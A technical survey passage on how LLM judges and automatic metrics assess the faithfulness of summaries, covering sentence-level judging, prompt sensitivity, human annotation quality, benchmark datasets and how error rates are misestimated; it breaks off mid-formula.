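When GPT-4o and Gemini judged a long response as a whole, they accepted nearly everything and did little better than chance. Most of their improvement came from judging each sentence separately, and the rest came from the strict wording. Claude improved much less because it began to reject a third of the accurate responses.

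If a summary passes only when every sentence does, a judge that wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, independently of one another, will pass a faithful five-sentence summary only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Error rates of this size are realistic. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a human annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. Some of these disagreements were unsupported sentences that the judge accepted, so the rate of wrong rejections is lower.

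Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, found the same trade-off with newer models. GauntletScore, which their company sells, splits a claim into parts, has several models check each part and combines the answers by a fixed rule. On summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading a summary one sentence at a time. On single sentences from Wikipedia, however, it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while the same model alone accepted 88%. This fits the finding in *MiniCheck* that breaking single sentences into atomic facts did not help GPT-4. Separating the sentences of a summary is useful, but dividing them further seems to help little.

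### When the judge knows better than the source

A judge may rely on what it learned in training instead of on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with GPT-4o-mini, the judge whose scores were least affected by irrelevant edits in their other experiments. They took claims from Wikipedia and paired each with a false variant and an article rewritten to support that variant. If the rewritten article puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, a judge that relies only on the source should score "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" higher than "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", even though the second claim is the true one.

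With the rewritten articles, GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported claim higher than the supported one in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2%. The average difference between its scores for supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with the rewritten articles. Parametric knowledge therefore probably influences the verdict, though some of the effect could come from the rewritten articles if they support their claims less clearly than real ones do.

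The 3% comes from an extreme test and does not estimate how often a judge goes wrong on ordinary summaries, because most news articles do not contradict what a model has learned. Even in this test, the judge rarely preferred the wrong claim. But the test leaves out a more common problem, in which a summary adds a true detail that the source does not mention, such as the library's opening date. Nothing in the source contradicts such a detail, so a judge that learned it in training may be more likely to accept it. The experiment covered only one small model from 2024, and newer models have learned more facts.

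Some prompts encourage the judge to accept claims that are true but not supported by the source. *HalluScan* instructs its judge to assess claims against the context "and general knowledge". G-Eval's prompt for QAGS asks about "untruthful or misleading facts that are not supported by the source text", which a model could take to mean that true additions don't count as errors.

The wording of the prompt still affects recent models. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. People had labelled each answer for truth. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the human labels when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct than when it asked whether a reference answer supported it. A prompt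 for judging the faithfulness of a summary should instead ask only whether the source text supports the summary.

### Accuracy, stability and cost of recent judges

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's gpt-6-sol on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a human-labelled collection of summaries, answers and descriptions of data. The model's balanced accuracy was 83% overall and 82% on the 900 summaries. Over the whole set, it caught 94% of the unfaithful responses but also flagged 29% of the faithful ones. It caught 78% of the responses whose only errors annotators had marked as subtle. Older models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2 wrote the RAGTruth responses, so the test may not reflect the errors of current summarisers.

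Hobbs and Hinson report similar accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, which has grown to 29,320 claims. An unnamed general-purpose frontier model had a balanced accuracy of 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims. It was correct on 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones. *MiniCheck* reported 75.3% for GPT-4 on a smaller version of the benchmark in 2024. Language models have improved since then by far more than this difference suggests, so part of the remaining gap to 100% may come from the human labels.

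A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need checking. Across five kinds of error, only one of which concerned faithfulness to a source, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts. A person who reviewed only the rest would miss 69% of its wrong verdicts.

Ratings also change with the prompt. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), leaving the list of valid scores out of the prompt changed about 30% of ratings by one point. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect for the second version of FACTS Grounding. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, they tested the old prompt and a slightly modified one on 320 human-labelled responses. Their figures imply that GPT-5 accepted 93% of the accurate responses and rejected 28% of the inaccurate ones with the old prompt, but accepted 73% and rejected 68% with the new one. The change raised GPT-5's macro-F1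 from 61.8 to 65.2 but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 63.4 to 51.3. Developers therefore need to retest a prompt before using it with a different model.

Judges also go out of date. Within a year, Cheng and colleagues replaced all three original FACTS judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The new panel has no Claude model, which could disadvantage the several Claude models still on the leaderboard if judges favour models from their own family. Hobbs and Hinson warn that providers can change or withdraw the hosted models their system uses, which would make an exact rerun impossible.

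A single verdict costs little. Liu, Xue and colleagues paid about $4.10 per 1,000 RAGTruth responses judged by gpt-6-sol, which took two seconds per response. Using a panel multiplies this cost, as does repeated sampling when the provider charges for every call. The researchers also tested decision models, which were introduced in 2026 and return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The cheapest, Perplexity's Decider, cost about three cents per 1,000 responses and matched gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth as a whole. Sending the fifth of cases where Decider was least confident to a second decision model raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, at about 1% of gpt-6-sol's cost.

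Decider, the cheaper model, is weaker on summaries than its overall result suggests. It scored 72% on them, while gpt-6-sol scored 82%. On responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest models represented in the collection, Decider's balanced accuracy was 54%, close to chance, and gpt-6-sol's was 80%.

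## How metrics are tested against human judgements

The accuracy figures for checkers and LLM judges come from comparing a metric's verdicts with human labels. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, call this meta-evaluation. The result depends on the metric, but also on which summaries the researchers chose, who read them and what the readers had to decide.

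### How a test set is made

Researchers start with source documents, usually news articles, and collect summaries of them from several systems of different quality, so that the set contains enough errors. SEAHORSE, one of the sets that Dai and colleagues review, includes summaries from models whose training stopped after only 250 steps. Inserting errors into correct summaries takes less work, because the researcher already knows the right label. *MiniCheck* left such sets out of LLM-AggreFact because inserted errors differ from the ones models make.

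Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through online marketplaces, label quickly. In one project that Dai and colleagues describe, a crowdsourcing platform delivered 7,000 annotations in a day, while three students took about ten days to produce 4,200. "Expert" annotators in this field usually have experience of summarisation or language processing but may know little about the subject of the text.

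Annotators may mark the unsupported words, label each sentence as supported or unsupported, or rate the whole summary from 1 to 5. Suppose a summary of the library story says "The council voted to close the library. It opened in 1931." An annotator labelling sentences would mark the first as supported and the second as unsupported. On a five-point scale, one person might give the summary a 4 because its main point is right, and another a 2 because it contains an invented date. Pagnoni and colleagues tried rating whole summaries in a pilot for FRANK, their test set, but switched to single sentences partly because annotators agreed less about whole summaries.

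In most datasets, annotators' differing ratings are combined by majority vote or averaging, but in others the annotators look again. For a set of product-review summaries, *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) had three raters discuss and re-rate every case where their scores differed by two points or more. Discussion corrects oversights, but the final ratings are no longer independent, so high agreement afterwards is weaker evidence that they are right.

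### The main test sets

| Set | Size | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 474 summaries | 3 crowd workers | Each sentence consistent or not |
| SummEval | 1,600 summaries, from 16 systems and 100 articles | 5 crowd workers and 3 experts | 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance |
| FRANK | 2,250 summaries, from 9 systems and 500 articles | 3 crowd workers | Each sentence factual or not, with the type of error |
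| AggreFact | About 9,300 summaries from nine older sets | Varies | Each summary consistent or not |
| LLM-AggreFact | About 13,000 test claims at first, more since | Varies | Each claim supported or not |

SummEval uses only CNN/DailyMail articles. QAGS and FRANK also cover XSum.

FRANK's annotators first decided whether a sentence was factual and, if not, chose from the seven error types. To qualify, they had to score at least 85% on a test. During the annotation, Pagnoni and colleagues inserted sentences with deliberate errors and blocked anyone who missed too many. A summary's score is the average over its sentences, so a summary with one non-factual sentence out of three scores 0.67.

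Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) introduced AggreFact in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*. They merged nine datasets, including the three above, converted all the labels to yes or no, and removed duplicates.

LLM-AggreFact takes AggreFact's newest summaries and adds claims from other tasks, most of them written by language models. These are the test portions:

| Dataset | Claims | Number | Unsupported |
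|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
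| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and descriptions of data | Added later | – |

*MiniCheck* counts claims as unsupported if the original labels marked them as partially supported. Only four of the first ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact consist of summaries, and they supply a fifth of the claims, so a metric can have a good average on LLM-AggreFact without doing well on summaries. GPT-4 had a slightly higher average than the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck but scored three points lower on the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

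*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* states that expert annotators labelled all the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, but one of them, AggreFact, includes crowd workers' labels from QAGS and FRANK.

### Partial correlation and FRANK's results

Because FRANK mixes two datasets and nine systems, Pagnoni and colleagues report partial correlations, which remove agreement due only to those differences. An extreme case with invented scores shows how much this can matter:

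| Group | Human score | Metric score | Human score minus group average | Metric score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The ordinary Pearson correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.84, although the metric prefers the worse summary in both groups. Partial correlation exposes this. Pagnoni and colleagues put all the summaries that one system wrote for one dataset in a group, g. They subtract the group's average from each score and correlate what is left:

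partial r = corr(M − M̄_g, H − H̄_g)

M is the metric's score, H is the human score, and the bars mark group averages. In the example, the result is −1.

These are the partial Pearson correlations on FRANK. DAE is an entailment metric that checks grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. FEQA is a question-answering metric similar to QAGS.

| Metric | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
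|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Even the best correlation, 0.27, is low. It means that BERTScore accounts for about 7% of the variation in human scores within a group (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

Pagnoni and colleagues report that the entailment metrics' performance drops by a factor of four on XSum, though the drop is slightly larger in the rounded figures above. They suggest that this is because the metrics miss XSum's many out-of-article errors. FactCC's training probably also contributed, since its artificial errors came from CNN/DailyMail articles. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that simple artificial errors do not resemble the ones models make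 on XSum.

The loss does not show up in the Spearman correlations, however. FactCC falls only from 0.33 to 0.25, and DAE rises from 0.24 to 0.28. The Pearson figures are probably more reliable, because most XSum summaries in FRANK have a human score of zero, and subtracting the group average turns these zeros into slightly different numbers for each system. Ranking these numbers can then bring back the differences between systems that the subtraction was meant to remove. One simple baseline had a Pearson correlation of 0.00 on XSum and a Spearman correlation of −0.45, which is hard to explain otherwise.

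The error labels also show which errors each metric detects. Pagnoni and colleagues recalculated the correlations with one group of errors left out at a time. If a metric's correlation fell, the metric was good at detecting the errors left out. BERTScore's correlation came mainly from out-of-article and grammatical errors. FactCC was the best at detecting wrong actions, participants and circumstances. DAE was the best at detecting errors in the links between sentences, such as a pronoun without an antecedent, for which FactCC was almost useless.

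### Why old results carry over poorly

A test set also becomes outdated, because its summaries come from the systems available when it was built. On CNN/DailyMail, 75% of the summaries by the oldest type of system in FRANK contained an error, compared with 24% for BART. The remaining errors are harder to find. Older systems often repeated themselves or wrote broken sentences, while a third of BART's errors involved pronouns and other references.

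Tang and colleagues divided AggreFact's systems into three generations to measure the effect. The oldest were built before the Transformer, the design behind BERT and all the later models in this comparison. The newest were fine-tuned versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS. The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, for the first and last generations:

| Metric | CNN/DailyMail, oldest | CNN/DailyMail, newest | XSum, oldest | XSum, newest |
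|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 56.1 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

QAFactEval falls from first to last among these five metrics on CNN/DailyMail. About 73% of AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries come from the oldest generation of summarisers, so an average over all of them would mostly measure how well metrics catch errors that summarisers no longer make. The metrics did not get worse on XSum, but most were already poor there.

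The rankings on the newest summaries are also fragile. The figures above use a separate threshold for each source dataset and generation. When Tang and colleagues used a single threshold for the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv fell to 61.0%, the lowest of the five trained metrics they tested, and QuestEval rose to 70.2%, the highest. The 95% confidence intervals were plus or minus three to four points.

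Such results are noisy because errors are rare. LLM-AggreFact's test set has 558 of these CNN/DailyMail summaries, but only about 56 are unsupported. If a metric flags half of those 56, the 95% interval for its true negative rate runs from about 37% to 63%.

The newest summarization systems in the benchmarks date from around 2020. Dai and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, although automatic metrics scored GPT-3's much lower. Tang and colleagues recommend adding summaries from new systems to benchmarks as those systems appear.

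### FaithBench and hard cases

*FaithBench* (2024) contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles, written by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The annotators could label content as consistent or hallucinated, or use one of two labels for grey areas, "questionable" and "benign".

Hallucination detectors were right about 50% of the time on *FaithBench*, which selected articles whose summaries detectors had often disagreed about. When two detectors give opposite verdicts, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such cases must be 50%. A set like this is useful for comparing new detectors on difficult material, but it cannot show how often a detector fails on typical summaries. *FaithBench* warns that its rankings may not hold for all summaries.

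*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a follow-up, got much better results on the same set with FaithJudge, a method that shows an LLM judge how people labelled other summaries of the same article. Balanced accuracy ranged from 60.8% with a small Llama model to 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. A majority vote of three models reached 80.7%, only slightly above the 79.5% of its best member, GPT-4o. The human examples probably help a great deal, since they show where in the article models tend to go wrong, but a developer checking a summary of a new article doesn't have them.

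### Medical summaries

Most of these test sets consist of news, so good results on them may not carry over to specialist texts. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which question-answering and entailment metrics had Spearman correlations with human judgements of 0.45 to 0.59 on news but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text.

Question-answering metrics are at a disadvantage in specialised fields because they usually build their questions around names of people, places and organisations. A summary of a medical trial can get all the names right and still be wrong about which patients took the drug, what the comparison group received or whether the difference was statistically significant. Software that recognises such details may not exist for a narrow field.

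Human judgements also depend on who makes them. Annotators with a background in language processing can spot a swapped name but may not notice that "reduced the risk" overstates a result. Dai and colleagues want the people who write and read such summaries to help with the labelling and its instructions.

### Close scores and small samples

Developers often use metrics to decide whether a new system is better than the last one. Test sets make this look easier than it is, because they include systems of very different quality. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that new systems beat older ones by an average of only 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. They then calculated Kendall's τ for pairs of systems no further apart than that, using SummEval and REALSumm, another set of ratings for CNN/DailyMail summaries:

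| | All pairs of systems | Pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

BERTScore had the same problem. On SummEval, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.77 for all pairs of systems to 0.42 for the closest fifth. The ratings measured how well summaries cover the important content, so these figures do not directly measure how the metrics handle faithfulness. But any metric will rank two similar systems less reliably than a good one and a bad one.

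Even this conclusion rests on little evidence. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24. Deutsch and colleagues also note that there may be too few human ratings to show which of two similar systems is better. The ordinary correlations are uncertain as well. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.84, a range that includes both no correlation and a strong one.

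Part of the uncertainty is easy to remove. Researchers usually average a metric's scores over the 100 or so articles that people have labelled, but a metric can score the whole CNN/DailyMail test set of 11,490 articles. Doing so narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 51% on SummEval and 16% on REALSumm. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the human ratings. If people rated the same systems on two different random samples of 100 articles, the two rankings would agree at a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

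Faithfulness datasets cover even fewer systems. Godbole and Jia point out that no dataset in LLM-AggreFact has more than six, which makes correlations unreliable. Six systems form 15 pairs, so misordering one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.87, and misordering a second lowers it to 0.73. Godbole and Jia therefore rely mainly on counting misordered pairs. They also find that metrics with equal accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong.

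### Correlation with the wrong quality

A metric may correlate with human ratings of faithfulness without measuring faithfulness. Good summarisers tend to be both fluent and faithful, so a metric that only measured fluency would still give faithful summaries higher scores on average.

Dai and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ernst and colleagues found this problem in SummEval. Metrics that use reference summaries correlated well with the ratings of fluency and consistency. Ernst and colleagues then replaced every person's name in the summaries with a different name from the article, which made the summaries unfaithful, and put every verb in its dictionary form, which made them ungrammatical. The metrics failed to detect either change.

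Ernst and colleagues propose holding the other quality steady. To test a faithfulness metric, one can sort the summaries into groups with nearly equal fluency ratings, calculate the metric's correlation with the faithfulness ratings within each group, and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. This works like partial correlation, except that it controls for a rating instead of the system and dataset. It needs ratings for both qualities, which many faithfulness datasets don't have.

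Human annotators can also confuse one quality of a summary with another. In a study by Liu and colleagues, cited by Dai and colleagues, one group rated summaries without seeing the articles, and another rated how well the summaries covered the articles' important content. The two sets of ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.926. The first group could not know what the articles covered, so the second group was probably responding largely to style or length. An annotator judging faithfulness in a hurry could just as easily trust a false sentence because it is well written.

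### How reliable the human labels are

Plain agreement between annotators is misleading when most claims are supported. Suppose two people each call 90% of claims supported and agree on 90% of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

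Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also works for ratings on a scale. The table lists agreement on several test sets, including CLIFF, one of the nine sets in AggreFact:

| Set | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS, XSum | 3 crowd workers | 0.34 |
| CLIFF, XSum | 2 experts | 0.35 |
| CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | 2 experts | 0.45 |
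| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 3 crowd workers | 0.51 |
| FRANK | 3 crowd workers | 0.58 |
| SummEval, after a second round | 3 experts | 0.71 |
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | 3 trained annotators | 0.80 |

The agreement figures for CLIFF and SummEval aren't strictly comparable, because CLIFF's annotators labelled single words and SummEval's rated whole summaries. Still, expertise alone does not guarantee agreement. *SummEval* (2020) reports that its experts agreed less in their first round (0.41) than its crowd workers (0.49), and reached 0.71 only after further instruction and a second round.

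Agreement among annotators also doesn't prove that their labels are right. In SummEval, the correlation between the crowd workers' ratings and the experts' was close to zero. The experts gave lower consistency ratings to summaries with errors, but the crowd workers did not. *HaRiM+* (2022) therefore uses only the experts' ratings, as other work on SummEval does.

Crowd workers can label errors more reliably with training and regular checks. FRANK's majority labels agreed with an expert's at κ = 0.86 on 201 sentences, while an earlier study with three crowd workers reached 0.65. The workers still missed some errors. When two of them marked a reference without an antecedent, such as "he" in a summary that mentions no man, and the third disagreed, the third chose "no error" about 70% of the time. Someone who has just read the article knows who "he" is and can easily overlook that he isn't identified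 in the summary. Agreement on the type of error was much lower, at 0.39.

Two teams can label the same summary differently. While merging nine sets of labelled summaries, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with conflicting labels, 98 of which appeared in both FRANK and the data from Maynez and colleagues. They chose the labels for these summaries themselves. Some conflicts arise because teams define faithfulness differently. Dai and colleagues note that under SummEval's instructions, annotators judge whether a summary reproduces all facts accurately, while the instructions for the TRUE benchmark exclude personal and social statements.

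Other cases are ambiguous under any definition. While checking *MiniCheck*'s synthetic training data, its researchers found a claim that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The document said only that the couple lived there after the wedding. A reader can reasonably assume, but not confirm, that they also married there. Three of the researchers labelled 80 such examples separately and then agreed on final labels. On average, their individual labels matched the final ones 85% of the time for one type of example and 88% for the other. A metric with similar accuracy on such material would be about as good as one careful reader, and it would be hard to show that it was any better.

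Annotators' mistakes distort the evaluation of a metric most when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and annotators mislabel 5% of all claims at random. Of every 1,000 claims, they would correctly mark 95 as unsupported and wrongly mark another 45. A perfect metric would then appear to catch only 95 of 140 unsupported claims, or 68%, and its balanced accuracy would be 84%. As summarisers improve and unsupported claims become rarer, the same rate of mislabelling makes it harder to tell a good metric from a perfect one.

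Better human labels cost more. *UniSumEval* (2024) admitted only workers with a perfect score on a ten-question test and paid them 50% above the average American minimum wage. Labelling 2,025 summaries for three qualities cost more than $30,000, or about $15 per summary. But a survey cited by Dai and colleagues found that only seven of 71 papers with human evaluations of summaries described any quality control.

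### Proposed remedies

Dai and colleagues propose testing a metric in stages, beginning with the cheapest:

1. Check that it notices serious damage to good summaries, such as swapped names. Controlled edits like these need no new human labels.
2. Compare it with existing human judgements of systems of varying quality.
3. Collect new judgements on the best current systems, which are probably close in quality, and see whether the metric can tell them apart.
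4. Test whether it agrees with people about pairs of individual summaries and can find finer errors.

The order saves money, because a metric that fails the first stage needn't go through the expensive ones. It also addresses the problems of confounded ratings and close scores. The third stage is the hardest, because it needs new labels whenever summarisers improve and many labels to tell similar systems apart. Deutsch and colleagues suggest having people compare two similar systems' summaries directly, instead of rating summaries from many different systems.

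Dai and colleagues also call for sets that cover more domains and more lengths and styles of summary. They want researchers to reuse earlier instructions and error categories, train and screen their annotators, and document how they made each set. Reports of failed attempts would help too. In one, five crowd workers rated 14 systems, and the average consistency scores ranged only from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 5, which the researchers thought was too narrow to be believable.

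The right test depends on what the metric is for. Correlation with human judgements suits a developer comparing summarisers or candidate summaries. A developer who wants to block unfaithful summaries before anyone reads them needs to know how many the metric catches and how many faithful summaries it wrongly rejects, preferably measured on labelled examples from their own documents.

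## Why metrics with equal accuracy give different answers

Two metrics can have the same balanced accuracy and still make different mistakes. To measure how much this matters in practice, Godbole and Jia ran five metrics on the validation part of LLM-AggreFact. Two were the LLM judges GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three were MiniCheck checkers (Bespoke-7B and the versions based on Flan-T5 and RoBERTa). They treated the four kinds of text in RAGTruth as separate datasets, which made 14 in all. In 12 of these, the claims come from several systems, so they could compare each system's error rate (the share of its claims that are unsupported) with the rate estimated with each metric.

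### Disagreement about single claims

Bespoke-7B has an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4-turbo has 76.2%. Godbole and Jia recalculated the averages over their 14 datasets and got 76.7% for Bespoke-7B and 76.9% for GPT-4-turbo, so it is uncertain which is more accurate.

The overlap between two metrics is the number of claims that both reject divided by the number that at least one rejects. If each metric rejects 100 claims and 60 of these are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The overlap between Bespoke-7B and GPT-4-turbo was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It was lower where unsupported claims were rare, probably because a larger share of the rejections there are wrong and the two metrics seldom wrongly reject the same claims. A developer who reads the rejected claims to find out what a summariser gets wrong could therefore reach different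 conclusions depending on the metric.

### One balanced accuracy, two error rates

The clearest case is ExpertQA, where GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B have nearly opposite rates. Suppose metric A has GPT-4-turbo's rates, metric B has exactly the reverse, and each checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported:

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 68% | 53% |
| True negative rate | 53% | 68% |
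| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 53 of 100 | 68 of 100 |
| Supported claims rejected | 288 of 900 | 423 of 900 |
| Reported error rate | 34.1% | 49.1% |

The true error rate is 10%. Both metrics report much higher rates because supported claims are nine times as common as unsupported ones, so wrong rejections far outnumber correct ones.

A metric reports the right error rate only when its wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which this happens. In terms of error rates, it is:

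balance point = (1 − TPR) / [(1 − TPR) + (1 − TNR)]

A metric's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) determine its balance point, the error rate at which its estimate is correct. The metric overstates error rates below this point and understates those above it. The balance point is 40.5% for metric A and 59.5% for metric B.

### From claims to summaries

TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries, has errors in both directions. The table gives results for one of its six summarisers. The balance points are calculated from the rates Godbole and Jia report for the whole dataset. In the last column, a summary counts as unfaithful if any of its claims is unsupported.

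| Judged by | Balanced accuracy | Balance point | Unsupported claims | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 5.9% | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 72.1% | 15.0% | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 68.4% | 29.0% | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 68.8% | 40.2% | 31.4% | 78.8% |

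The three metrics with balance points below the true rate understate it, and the other two overstate it. GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa checker have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one reports a fifth as many unsupported claims as the other.

The gaps more than double for whole summaries. GPT-4-turbo's estimate is 12.9 points too low for claims and 29.8 points too low for summaries, while the RoBERTa checker's is 12.2 and 29.8 points too high. The strict rule explains most of the increase. If a summary has three claims and each is unsupported with probability e, independently of the others, the summary is unfaithful with probability 1 − (1 − e)³. Claim error rates of 6.3%, 19.2% and 31.4% then become summary error rates of 18%, 47% and 68%. GPT-4-turbo's error is unusually large for this summariser. For the other five, its estimates were about 7 or 8 points too low for claims and 13 to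 15 for summaries.

A metric can behave differently from one dataset to the next. On TofuEval-MeetingBank, a set of council meeting summaries, GPT-4-turbo's balance point is 21%, close to the true error rates of 12% to 22%. Its estimates were within 4 percentage points of the true rate for claims and within 8 for summaries. GPT-3.5-turbo's estimates, which were too low on the interviews, were up to 21 points too high for claims and 31 for summaries.

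How much mistakes grow also depends on how unsupported claims are spread across summaries, and metrics and people disagree about that too. In one part of AggreFact, *Averaging Bias* found that a human annotator saw a mix of faithful and unfaithful sentences in only 4% of summaries, while LLM judges saw a mix in 47%. In the CNN/DailyMail part, the figures were 28% for the annotator and 14% for the judges. These percentages are rough because the annotator read only 25 summaries from each part.

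### Headroom and rankings

Benchmark designers want to know how much the best system could still improve. Godbole and Jia call this the headroom and measure it as the lowest error rate among the systems. On the interview summaries, it is 18.6% of claims according to people, 6.3% according to GPT-4-turbo and 29.7% according to the RoBERTa checker. A designer who relied on GPT-4-turbo would think the task was nearly solved, while one who relied on the RoBERTa checker would think the best system got almost a third of its claims wrong.

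How far a metric misestimates the headroom can also depend on the system being evaluated. On RAGTruth's summaries of recent news, GPT-4-turbo as the metric overstated the headroom by 7.3 points for the models with 7 billion parameters but only 0.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. A developer relying on these estimates would overestimate the gain from moving to a larger model.

To test how well metrics rank systems, Godbole and Jia checked whether the error rates of each pair of systems differed significantly, first by the human labels and then by each metric. A metric got a pair wrong if it showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that the human labels showed. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average and Bespoke-7B got 20% wrong. Neither rated the worse system significantly better in any pair, but the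 RoBERTa checker did so once, on answers to search questions.

The two TofuEval sets show both kinds of mistake. On the interviews, people found no significant difference in any of the 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo found five. On the council meetings, people found five differences. GPT-4-turbo detected two of them and Bespoke-7B detected none. These counts favor metrics that rarely find differences, since one that never found any would get every interview pair right.

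Metrics with higher balanced accuracy did not always rank systems better. Across six datasets with six systems each, the average Kendall correlation between a metric's ranking and the human ranking was 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo, 0.80 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B, although Bespoke-7B is over four points more accurate than GPT-3.5-turbo. With so few systems, one or two swapped pairs could account for much of the gap.

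### Tuning the threshold

If a metric outputs a score, a developer can set the threshold so that the metric rejects the same share of claims as people did in a labelled sample. Suppose people find 10 unsupported claims in a sample of 100. The developer sets the threshold just above the tenth-lowest score, so the metric also rejects 10 claims. These may not be the 10 that people found, because the method only ensures that the metric wrongly rejects as many claims as it wrongly accepts.

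A metric's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections stop cancelling out when the error rate changes. Suppose the tuned threshold accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 55% of unsupported ones. If 10% of claims are unsupported, the metric rejects 5.5% of all claims correctly and 4.5% wrongly, so it reports the true error rate of 10%. But it would report 20% for a new system with a true error rate of 30%, and 6% for one with a true error rate of 2%. Tuning on one system therefore makes others look more alike than they are.

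Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy serves a different aim and can make the estimate worse. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare the unsupported ones are, so the chosen threshold can wrongly reject many supported claims to catch a few more unsupported ones.

### Correcting the reported rate

The other method leaves the verdicts alone and corrects the total. It needs no scores, so it also works for an LLM judge that answers only yes or no. If e is the true error rate, the metric rejects this share of all claims:

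r = TNR · e + (1 − TPR)(1 − e)

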